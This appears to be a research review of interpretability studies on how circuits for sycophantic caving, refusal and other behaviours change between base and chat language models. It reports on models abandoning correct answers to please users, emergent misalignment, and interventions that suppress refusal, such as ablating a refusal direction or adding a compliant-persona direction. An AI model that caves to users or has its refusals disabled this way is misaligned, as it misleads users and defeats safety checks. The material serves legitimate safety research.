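Both circuits contain heads 1, 2 and 3, so comparing their heads shows no change. They share two of the four edges found in either circuit, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. The distance is 0.85 before rescaling, and 0.60 of that comes from head 1 getting stronger, which the other two comparisons do not detect. If the user's suggestion lowers the right answer's lead by 3 in the base model and 3.5 in the chat model, and the circuits alone lower it by 2.5 and 3, their faithfulness is 83% and 86%. From this table, researchers could truthfully report that the circuit stayed the same, that half of it changed, or that it mainly grew stronger.

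Each of these numbers also needs a baseline, because even circuits for different tasks in one model share many edges. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its 100 strongest edges with the circuit for multiplication and division. So if a base and a chat model share half their strongest edges, the overlap may only reflect general machinery for reading numbers or choosing an answer. Differences need a baseline too, because searching the same model with a different sample of prompts will return a somewhat different circuit. Chen, Chen and colleagues measure this with *circuit stability*, the rank correlation between edge effects from two random samples, each a fifth of the data. A difference between checkpoints is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the difference between samples.

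### Why some studies find stable circuits and others find moving ones

Wang and colleagues chose tasks that the base model could not do well. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem with *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On number sequences, accuracy rose from 15.7% to between 67% and 93%, depending on how many parameters they trained. They searched for a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. Faithfulness stayed above 80% throughout, except on addition and subtraction before fine-tuning, where it was 77.52%.

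This does not mean that the model computed its answers in the same way throughout. Before fine-tuning, a faithful circuit for number sequences reproduces a mostly wrong computation. The faithfulness values were also high partly because the researchers let each circuit have 5% of all edges to push faithfulness above 70%. Their direct comparison of the circuits is more informative. They counted the nodes and edges that changed from one checkpoint to the next and divided each count by the number in the initial circuit. On average, the rate of change for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed, and the changes became smaller as training went on. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on tasks such as entity tracking, in which fine-tuning only added some components to the circuit.

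Some of the gap between nodes and edges comes from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so rerouting a head's output changes edges but not nodes, as with head 3 in the table. Rerouting can still matter for a safety claim, because it can change what triggers a mechanism.

Chen, Chen and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned all the weights of two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on one target task at a time, while also training them to keep their existing outputs on a set of science questions. The circuits for the target tasks moved away from their starting point during training, and the attention parts generally moved further than the MLP parts. In Mistral-7B, the distances for attention and MLPs were 1.65 and 0.84 on a task of continuing repeated text, and 1.20 and 0.41 on a set of factual questions (in units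 of $10^{-5}$). The units have no meaning of their own, so these figures show that attention changed more than the MLPs but not whether either change was large.

To test whether circuits move only because the model is still learning the task, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 500 examples per task that it already answered correctly. The circuits still moved, though less. Attention distances were between 0.80 and 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks on which the model began below 40% accuracy. On one mastered task, choosing the right pronoun for a name, the MLP parts moved slightly more than the attention parts, contrary to the general pattern. Accuracy on the mastered examples also fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, so the behaviour was not quite constant.

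It is hard to judge how much of this movement is real. The tasks with the largest attention distances also had the least stable attention circuits, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between two samples of data. Search results that vary this much within one checkpoint will also vary between checkpoints. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 on the mastered examples, so the smaller movement there is more trustworthy.

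The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in both the initial circuit alone was not enough to find the parts of the model that mattered after training. Both also used circuits to decide which parts of a model to train. When Chen, Chen and colleagues trained only the 800 components in the circuit found before fine-tuning, the model did no better at arithmetic than when they trained 800 random ones. It did better when they instead used the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the layers where edges changed most, and the model reached 82.7% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 77.5% when they picked the layers at random. But they found those layers by comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning, so they too needed the later circuit.

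Neither study looked at a chat model. Both trained base models on narrow tasks, whereas post-training covers a very wide range of conversations and usually uses several training methods. It is not obvious which kind of training should change a circuit more. Breadth may increase the change. When Chen, Chen and colleagues raised from none to ten the number of other tasks on which the model had to keep its behaviour, the attention distance for repeated text rose from 1.43 to 1.85. But chat training may put little direct pressure on the circuit in question.

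The comparison by Chen, Ying and colleagues is therefore more relevant, because it uses a chat model that Meta released. They had separated two groups of heads in this model using a control prompt that contains no opinion. In it, they swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, so the model's answer changes only because the right option has a different letter. Heads that matter both for this prompt and when the user states an opinion retrieve the answer, and most of them are in layer 17 or later. Other heads, in earlier layers, matter only when the user has stated an opinion, and the researchers call these *opinion heads*.

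Both groups of heads already existed in the base model. The base and chat models shared nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads, and the effects of all late heads correlated at 0.96 between the two models. They also shared seven of their ten strongest early heads, far more than the 0.2 or so that two random choices of ten from the 544 early heads would share on average. The correlation for early heads was 0.68. When Chen, Ying and colleagues changed only the form of the prompt within the chat model, for example from multiple choice to open questions, the effects of early heads correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. Post-training and the change of template together therefore altered the ranking of these heads somewhat more than a change of prompt format did.

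The size of the effects changed more. Regressing the chat model's effects on the base model's gave a slope of 1.01 for the late heads and 1.33 for the early ones, so post-training left answer retrieval nearly unchanged and strengthened the response to opinions. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This increase is larger than the slope implies, partly because selecting the strongest heads in the chat model favours those that post-training strengthened most, so the slope is a better guide to how the effects of heads found in the base model will change.

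These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared whole heads and did not measure the edges between them. The heads could have kept their role while many connections changed, as Wang and colleagues saw in arithmetic. Similarly, a one-third increase in the strength of the opinion heads would increase a circuit distance but hardly change a list of the most important heads. The main gap in the evidence is that the comparison with a released chat model covers only one base model and one behaviour.

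### What a successful replication supports

The presence claim about opinion heads is well supported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions where the model caved every time, patching the four strongest heads reduced caving to 13.5%. Researchers who started with the base model would probably have had most of these heads on their list of candidates. Testing those heads in the chat model would have been enough to show that they affect its answers, even if the two models' circuits did not match edge for edge. The claim would cover only prompts like the ones tested.

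Claiming that an intervention works in a chat model requires effect sizes from that model, and the experiments provide some. Ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy on prompts with a misleading opinion by up to 44%, and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6%. Effect sizes from the base model would have been a poor substitute because post-training strengthened these heads so much. Results from another chat model would also be a poor substitute, because in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it the opinion signal is spread over more heads, so removing a few has less effect. Accuracy on plain prompts with the same kind of question is also a narrow test of side effects. A developer who wanted to ablate these heads in a deployed assistant would have to check many other abilities, including some that depend on taking the user's views into account.

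Replication gives much less support to a claim that a behavior is absent. Chen, Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a user who asks "Are you sure?" instead of naming a wrong answer. The model abandoned a correct answer on 38.6% of questions, about as often as it gave in to a stated opinion (32.8%). Yet only four of the ten most important early heads were the same in both situations, and the correlation across early heads fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to expressed doubt carried the *correct* answer, apparently to suppress it. A developer who removed the opinion heads and then tested only with stated opinions could believe that caving was gone while a largely different set of heads still produced it when users expressed doubt.

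Other routes can also exist on the tested prompts. In the true-or-false task of Ahmad and colleagues, a core of one or two neurons in each of four chat models carries much of the judgement. When the researchers replaced the core's activation with its activation from the opposite statement, the models' total effect fell by only 53–57%. Nearly half of the effect therefore came from elsewhere, even though the core was now giving the wrong signal rather than none.

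The same experiments offer an explanation for backup components, which make ablation understate the importance of the part it removes. Ahmad and colleagues propose that many of them oppose the core all the time, and that removing the core simply releases this opposition. If $E_r$ is a later component's contribution to the right judgement when the core is at dose $\lambda$, then between full strength and full reversal

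$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ does not depend on the core and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed coefficient. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*: the weaker the core's signal, the more the component supports the right judgement. Of 81 components downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. The sample is not representative, since they looked only at components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. But they report the same response in the base models, so it is not a product of chat training.

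Counterweights make checkpoints harder to compare. Suppose ablating two heads reduces caving by less in the chat model than in the base model. Post-training may have weakened the heads, or it may have strengthened a counterweight and left the heads unchanged. In either case, the measured effect is correct for an intervention claim, because the counterweight is part of the model that the developer wants to change. But it would be a misleading measure of how much the heads themselves contribute.

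Searching again in the fine-tuned model finds some of the alternative routes. Patching in one direction misses redundant components, and patching in the other misses components that work only together, so Chen, Chen and colleagues search in both directions and combine the results. The resulting circuit is less likely to omit a redundant component that was active on the test prompts. It will still omit components that become active only on other prompts. Even a faithfulness of 100% could not reveal these, because faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the model on the test prompts.

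## Exchanging activations, weights and attention patterns between checkpoints

Rerunning an experiment can show that a base model and its chat version have the same heads and that the chat version gives in more, but not that those heads cause the difference, because post-training also changed the rest of the model. To test this, researchers copy an activation, a set of weights or an attention pattern from one model (the donor) into the other (the receiver). If the receiver then behaves like the donor, the copied part accounts for the difference between them. The method requires the two models to have corresponding parts, which a base model and its chat version usually do.

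Let $S$ be a measure of the behaviour. The fraction of the difference that an exchange moves is

$$M = \frac{S(\text{receiver with donor's part}) - S(\text{receiver})}{S(\text{donor}) - S(\text{receiver})}.$$

Suppose a base model caves on 20% of questions and its chat version on 60%. If the base model caves on 50% when it runs with the chat model's outputs for two heads, $M$ is 0.75, so these outputs are enough to produce most of the difference. If putting the base model's outputs for those heads into the chat model reduces its caving only to 50%, $M$ is 0.25, and most of the chat model's extra caving does not depend on those heads.

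### Entity tracking

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced *cross-model activation patching* in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The method moves an activation between two models given the same input, whereas ordinary patching moves an activation between two runs of one model on different inputs.

They used it to study *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of what a text says about each thing in it. Each prompt described seven boxes with one object in each, and the model had to name the object in one of them. The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions trained further on arithmetic, reached 82%, although that training included no prompts about boxes. A third version, Vicuna-7B, was trained further on user conversations and scored 67%.

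In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group appears to collect information about each box's part of the text. The second works out the position of the right object, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object. With all other heads ablated, this circuit reproduced all of Llama-7B's accuracy, 97% of Vicuna's, and 88–89% of the arithmetic models'. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. A new search in the arithmetic models found about 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72.

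Prakash and colleagues then tested which group of heads accounted for the higher accuracy by putting the fine-tuned models' outputs for each group into Llama-7B. The outputs of the object-fetching heads raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level, and those of the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but still substantial gain. These gains also showed that the base model could use the fine-tuned models' activations, which it might not have been able to do if fine-tuning had changed how they encode the information.

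But the object-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already contain any improvement that earlier heads made, and the difference may have arisen elsewhere. The researchers suspect that both the added heads and better encoding in the shared heads contributed. The experiment also provides little evidence about chat training. Vicuna was the only chat model, and its score differed from Llama-7B's by only one percentage point, so there was very little for an exchange to explain.

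Exchanging larger parts makes it harder to find where a difference between two checkpoints originates. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the hidden states of a whole layer between a base model and a preference-tuned version, and measures how much this changes the model's preference for the better of two replies. If an exchange replaces the whole residual stream at every position, the receiver gets everything the donor has computed up to that layer. This can show how deep in the network a difference has appeared, but cannot identify which component caused it.

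### Eight heads behind four kinds of caving

For caving, Gupta and colleagues combined several kinds of exchange. They call any text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it a *cue*, and they used four types:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B";
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model;
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option;
- an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong answer.

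Researchers usually treat these as separate biases. To test whether they share a mechanism, Gupta and colleagues reset one head at a time to its output on the prompt without the cue, and ranked the heads by how many wrong answers this reversed. Resetting the top eight together on other questions reversed 92% of the answer changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B (all chat versions), whereas resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test cases were also used to select the heads. In the two models where the researchers tried it, heads chosen without using one cue type still reversed 60–98% of the changes caused by that type. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%.

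The results so far all concern chat models. If post-training had built caving into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should reduce it. The researchers picked three *readers*, heads that attend most strongly to the letter of the suggested option, and three *writers*, heads that reverse many answers when reset but mostly attend elsewhere. They copied the base model's query and output weights for these six heads into the chat model. A head's query weights help determine where it attends, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. In the Tulu-3 checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, caving was 80% before the copy and 81–82% after it. In Gemma-2-2b, it fell from 100% to 95–99%.

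This null result could have meant that copying weights never changes much, so the researchers ran a positive control by copying early layers of the fine-tuned Tulu-3 checkpoint into its base model. Copying only the first two MLP layers raised caving from 21% to 57%, and copying the first twelve complete layers raised it to 90%. Copying weights can therefore change caving a great deal, but the weights that matter are apparently not in the six heads.

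Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Weight Patching*. They exchanged activations and weights between base and chat versions of Llama models, on instructions such as writing the answer in capital letters. Exchanging activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights mainly identified neurons in early MLP layers. Ablating the middle heads badly damaged performance on the capital-letters task, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons were also necessary, and restoring them recovered much of the behaviour. When they traced which neurons supplied the most important heads, they found many of the neurons that the weight exchange had identified.

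So a head can be essential to a behaviour that post-training introduced even if post-training hardly changed the head, because the head now receives a different input. That fits the caving results, including the strong effect of the first two MLP layers. But Sun and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their general account of source and routing components. Their most detailed tests used one instruction in a 3-billion-parameter model, and they studied only the six instructions they could find a reliable steering direction for.

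### How the chat template misleads comparisons

If the heads already work in the base model, the base model should cave too. Whether it appears to cave depends on the prompt format. Gupta and colleagues tested six pairs of models in plain text and in the chat template, using only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without a cue. The table shows how often each model caved.

| Model family | Plain text: base | Plain text: chat | Template: base | Template: chat |
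|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

Post-training lowers the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B caves in plain text, but with the template the rate rises from zero to almost half. A researcher who used only the template would therefore conclude that post-training taught the model to cave. With the template, the rate also rises in both Gemma models and in OLMo-2. Only the OLMo-2 increase remains in plain text, and it is not significant when the researchers measure it from generated answers instead of option-letter scores.

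Caving rates measured with the chat template are misleading for base models, because caving means abandoning a correct answer and most of these models rarely give one in chat format. Four of the six answered only 11–16% of the questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left 40 questions to compare, and the base model's answers to those were hardly typical of what it can do. A low caving rate with the template mostly reflects a base model's inability to handle the chat format.

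Plain text is better for testing whether post-training created a mechanism, because both the base and chat models can process it. But almost nobody uses a chat model without the chat format, so plain-text results do not show how often the assistant gives in during ordinary use.

Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, was enough to make it cave in chat format. On questions where Meta's chat model had caved, the tuned models chose the suggested wrong option 86–94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full Tulu-3 checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Models tuned on 200 code examples did so 81–91% of the time. The eight heads from Meta's chat model undid 54–73% of the changed answers after training on assistant examples and 37–58% after training on code, compared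 with at most 4% for random heads.

Some of this happens without training. Eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. The chat roles seem to matter, because the same text without them had little effect. On 41 prompts that the model answered correctly either way, it gave in on 46% after the turns with roles and on none after the same text without roles. However, that comparison was not planned in advance, and the prompts came from only 11 distinct questions.

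These experiments are the best evidence that post-training can activate a base-model mechanism without teaching the behaviour. A developer could therefore remove every sycophantic reply from the training data and still get a model that caves. A low rate of caving in the base model, measured in chat format, is also no reason to expect a low rate after post-training.

### Swapping attention between training stages

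The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning, then made the models somewhat more responsive to cues. Gupta and colleagues measured this with *susceptibility*, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. This measure also captures shifts too small to change the answer. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons between the preference-optimised checkpoint and the final one, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B version.

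To find the source of the increase, the researchers swapped *attention patterns*, which set how much each head draws from each earlier position. They recorded one checkpoint's patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader head, and ran the other checkpoint on the same prompt with those patterns. The receiving checkpoint's own weights still determined what information the heads moved. The swap shifted susceptibility 72–73% of the way to the donor's level in Tulu-3-8B and 61–62% in OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint was the receiver. The training stages differ by only about 7 percentage points on suggested answers, so the swap changed the wrong option's probability by roughly 4 or 5 points.

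Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set outside the middle and reader layers. This test failed at first because two random sets in Tulu-3 moved 63–74% of the difference. Both sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer head. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64–68%, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88–89%. The researchers also drew twenty new random sets for each model, this time excluding layer 17 in Tulu-3, and none moved as much as 30%.

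The researchers' explanation, that the difference can also act through the writer's layer, is plausible because middle layers feed later ones. If two parts lie on the same path, exchanging either can transfer most of the difference. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the results and tested it on the same questions, so the explanation needs to be confirmed on new ones.

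This was one of thirteen preset rules that the study did not meet. Another was that the *values*, the information that heads copy from the positions they attend to, would carry less than 30% of the difference. In Tulu-3 they carried 33–38%, so reinforcement learning changed more in that model than just which positions the heads attend to. In a test on new cue types, one random control moved 47%, above the preset limit of 30%. Another rule required that scaling attention to the cue move at least 60% of the difference in all four combinations of model and direction, but one reached only 51%. The researchers report all thirteen, but the dates on which they set the rules come from their own log, which nobody else can verify.

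The reader heads are the easiest to recognise because they attend directly to the suggested letter. Adjusting only these heads' attention to the cue to match the donor checkpoint did not move Tulu-3's behaviour towards the donor's at all, and moved OLMo-2's 36–37% of the way. Someone who starts from a base-model circuit therefore can't rule out a change in caving by checking that the reader heads' attention has stayed the same.

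### Reading the prompt with one model and answering with another

Exchanges can also separate the processing of the prompt from the writing of the answer. At each position, attention computes a *key*, which helps determine how strongly later positions attend to it, and a *value*, the information they receive from it. The *KV cache* stores both so that they need not be recomputed for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier positions influence later ones only through these keys and values. Replacing one model's cache with another's therefore lets the first model answer a prompt that the second processed.

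In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) did this for twelve narrow fine-tunes of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They call the unmodified models "base", but these were already chat models, so the experiment concerns later fine-tuning and is only indirect evidence about the step from base to chat.

Most conventions and dispositions transferred when the unmodified model used the fine-tuned model's cache. Conventions included always answering in German, and dispositions included sycophancy and *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the unmodified model never did. When the unmodified model answered using the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned.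 Most models fine-tuned for a convention or disposition largely lost it when they answered using the unmodified model's cache.

Capabilities learned in fine-tuning mostly did not transfer through the cache. When a model had learned to extract records in a particular format, or to parse sentences into a set of labels, giving its cache to the unmodified model did not transfer the skill. The unmodified model can already write German or give bad advice, so a cache that encodes the prompt differently may be enough to make it do so. But it has never learned the labels, and the cache of an ordinary fine-tuned model does not supply them.

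Loos and Eberle also replaced the cache token by token. The answers shifted mainly when they replaced it at a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, often at the last token of the prompt. These tokens are the same in every training example, which may be why training attaches the behaviour to them. A mechanism study on plain text leaves out the template, so it could miss this change.

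How much a model relies on its cache depends on how it was trained. With LoRA at the standard learning rate, the German-speaking Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when given the unmodified model's cache. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers were still German. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, had the same effect at much lower rates, and at the highest rate the cache itself carried little of the behaviour. Developers often train chat models with full fine-tuning, so the clear division between cache and weights may not apply to them. Loos and Eberle cite one test on real base and chat pairs, in which most chat models became more harmful when given their base model's cache. At least some safety behaviour therefore depends on how the chat model processes the prompt.

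### Hybrids and null results

Every exchange creates a hybrid that nobody trained, and it can behave unlike either original checkpoint. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes such a case in Apertus, an open model. The fine-tuned checkpoint scored −0.04 on the study's measure, but when the base model received that checkpoint's activations for the tokens after the text, its score fell to −0.48. This change was larger than the difference between the two checkpoints. The same kind of exchange worked much better in OLMo 2, where the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned one −0.50. The exchange at layer 12 brought the base model's score to −0.50 as well.

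An exchange can reach the donor's score without working in the normal way. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others produce the expected behaviour by activating a hidden pathway that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these cases are hard to tell apart in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

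Some experiments can separate the effect of the information in an activation from the disruption caused by moving it between checkpoints. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests how models carry digits in arithmetic. It inserts one checkpoint's activations from a problem with the opposite carry into another checkpoint. As a control, it inserts the first checkpoint's activations from the same problem, which leaves the carry unchanged, and subtracts the effect of this swap. For caving, the equivalent would be to give the chat model the base model's activations once with the cue and once without it. The control does not help when both models read the same input, as in entity tracking, because moving activations between checkpoints is then the whole intervention. In that case, exchanging random components is a partial substitute.

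A null result can mislead for a different reason. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests whether a change in a model's late layers still has its effect after the base model's early layers. Write $Y_{bc}$ for the rate of some behaviour with early layers from the base model and late layers from the chat model, and name the other combinations in the same way. The dependence on the early layers is

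$$(Y_{cc} - Y_{cb}) - (Y_{bc} - Y_{bb}).$$

Suppose that the base model caves on 20% of questions, the chat model on 60%, and both hybrids on 25% (again invented numbers). Putting the chat model's late layers into the base model adds only 5 points, which suggests that those layers matter little. Putting the base model's late layers into the chat model removes 35 points, which suggests that the late layers account for most of the 40-point gap. The dependence is $35 - 5 = 30$ points, so the changes to the late layers and to the earlier ones work mainly in combination, which an exchange in only one direction would not show.

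The same caution applies to the experiment that copied head weights. It shows that restoring the query and output weights of six heads is not enough to reduce caving. Post-training may still have changed those heads in a way that matters only together with changes elsewhere, and the experiment did not test most of the model's other weights.

### Which safety claims exchanges can support

For multiple-choice questions, there is strong evidence that the mechanism is present in chat models. Patching the eight heads changed the answers of three chat models prompted in their own templates, and patching random heads did not. The exchanges and the short training runs also give reason to think the mechanism came from pretraining, so a base model is a sensible place to look for it.

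Exchanges are less useful for claims about interventions, since a developer will rarely deploy a hybrid. The weight copy suggests that restoring the six heads' original weights would not cure caving. Reducing attention to the cue is more practical, and Gupta and colleagues tested its side effects. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting this attention to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the caving that a wrong suggestion added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion added. The intervention therefore mostly made the model less responsive to suggestions, whether right or wrong. Chat models from the same base also differ in how strongly they respond to cues. On the same questions, Meta's chat model was about 15 percentage points less susceptible than Tulu-3.

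Exchanges don't provide an error rate for a monitor, and the free-form results are direct evidence against an absence claim. When users stated a wrong belief about an open trivia question, Gemma-2-2b changed 154 of the 218 answers it had got right. Resetting the circuit reversed 15.6% of these changes, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Most changes to free-form answers, which are much closer to how people use an assistant, therefore persisted without this circuit's response to the user's stated belief.

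## Carrying over directions and probes

Patches and exchanges act on particular heads, layers or positions, but many proposed safety tools need only one vector in the residual stream. A developer might measure activations along it to detect harmful requests, or add it to make a model refuse more often. A vector from a base model may work unchanged in the chat model, need adjusting, or no longer represent the same thing.

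### Three ways to carry a direction

Researchers usually compute such a vector as a *difference of means*, like the steering vector for the suggested answer. With $A$ a set of prompts that have some property, such as harmful requests, $B$ a set without it, and $h(x)$ the activation at one layer and token position, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x).$$

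The same vector can serve as a probe that flags every prompt whose projection $v^\top h$ exceeds a threshold. A probe's vector can also come from fitting a classifier. Logistic regression, for example, finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two sets, and scores each prompt as $w^\top h + b$.

Subtracting the mean activations for one set of prompts from those for another gives a vector for any two sets, and that vector reflects every average difference between them. A "refusal direction" computed from harmful and harmless requests may therefore track only how harmful a request is. Showing whether the direction affects refusal requires adding it to the model's activations or ablating it.

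There are three ways to get from the base model's vector to one for the chat model:

- *Use it unchanged.* This is the strictest test, since success means that the old vector itself still works.
- *Map it.* Researchers run both models on the same prompts, fit a function that predicts the chat model's activations from the base model's, and pass the vector through that function. This can correct for a direction that has turned.
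- *Recompute it.* Researchers run the prompts for $A$ and $B$ through the chat model and subtract again. The result usually works well, but it is a new finding about the chat model, and only the method comes from the base-model study.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, measure how well a carried tool works by its *recovery*, its effect as a share of the native tool's:

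$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the result without any tool, and the native tool is the one researchers build in the target model itself. For example, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gives the right answer the highest probability on 34% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Choosing the answer whose activation lies furthest along the model's own direction for correctness raises accuracy to 78%. If a direction carried over from the base model reached 67%, its recovery would be $(67 - 34)/(78 - 34) = 75\%$.

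High recovery is of little use if the native tool is weak. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the native correctness direction raises accuracy on the science questions of the ARC benchmark only from 45% to 49%. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such targets because dividing by such a small effect gives unstable ratios.

### Refusal before chat training

Refusal is a hard test of whether a base-model direction carries over to a chat model, because many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted replies that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

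The researchers then computed a refusal direction in each base model and each chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and tested both directions in the base model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding either one raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and made the model refuse harmless requests too. Ablating the direction almost eliminated refusal. Earlier work had found the same effects in chat models, so the researchers concluded that one direction mediates refusal in both versions of these models and that post-training mostly reinforces it.

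The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. It refused about half of the requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Adding a direction to the base model still produced refusals, but ablation did not work. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablating the chat model's direction suppressed refusal, but ablating the base model's direction did not. This comparison is the most relevant to a safety claim about a chat model because it applies a vector from the base model to the chat model, whereas the successes with Gemma and Qwen came from interventions in the base models.

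One possible reason for the difference is assistant text in the pretraining data. LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came later and may have learned from text in which an assistant refuses requests. Qwen2 is the generation after Qwen 1.5, and its developers report that they deliberately added instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models to the pretraining data. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable than Gemma 2, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

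Assistant text cannot fully explain the refusals either, since LLaMA 1 also refused. Apologies for being unable to help are common on the internet, and a base model may predict that an assistant would decline. Such predictions depend heavily on the prompt. In an informal check, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and 100% when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant.

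Armstrong and colleagues leave refusal out of their tests on base models because they say these models "do not refuse reliably". This is compatible with the 2024 result, since they accept a model as a target for refusal only if it refuses at least half of harmful prompts without intervention, and an average of 48% falls just short. However, they set no such condition for the model that supplies the direction, and they used the chat version of Mistral-7B as a source even though it refuses only 9% of harmful prompts. They could also have carried a base model's direction into a chat model, but they did not, so their study provides no evidence on whether refusal carries over from base to chat.

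### Several directions and a persona

Newer work also suggests that chat models may refuse through more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These included refusing to help with crimes, declining incomplete requests and correcting users who treat the model as human. Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 between a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests.

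Even so, adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of harmful and benign requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Directions that the researchers rebuilt from sparse-autoencoder features had the same effect. A base-model direction could therefore make a chat model refuse without being close to the direction the chat model normally uses. Ablation is more informative. Removing the safety direction suppressed most refusals in Gemma but worked poorly in Llama, which Joad and colleagues attribute to redundant paths.

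A refusal direction may also have little effect because of something else in the chat model, such as a persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured refusal on 313 harmful prompts while adding a direction for a compliant persona. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B's chat version and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B's. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal direction.

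Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. Their main evidence is that projecting out the persona direction restored refusal to 96.8% in Llama, while projecting out a random direction did nothing. For that result, though, they removed the direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the direction acts late in the network. Neither result measures how often a persona suppresses refusal in ordinary use.

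If they are right, a base-model study could identify the refusal direction correctly and still miss what determines whether the chat model refuses. Post-training teaches the model an assistant persona, so the dependence may be new or much stronger in the chat model. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction could then predict a refusal when the model is about to comply.

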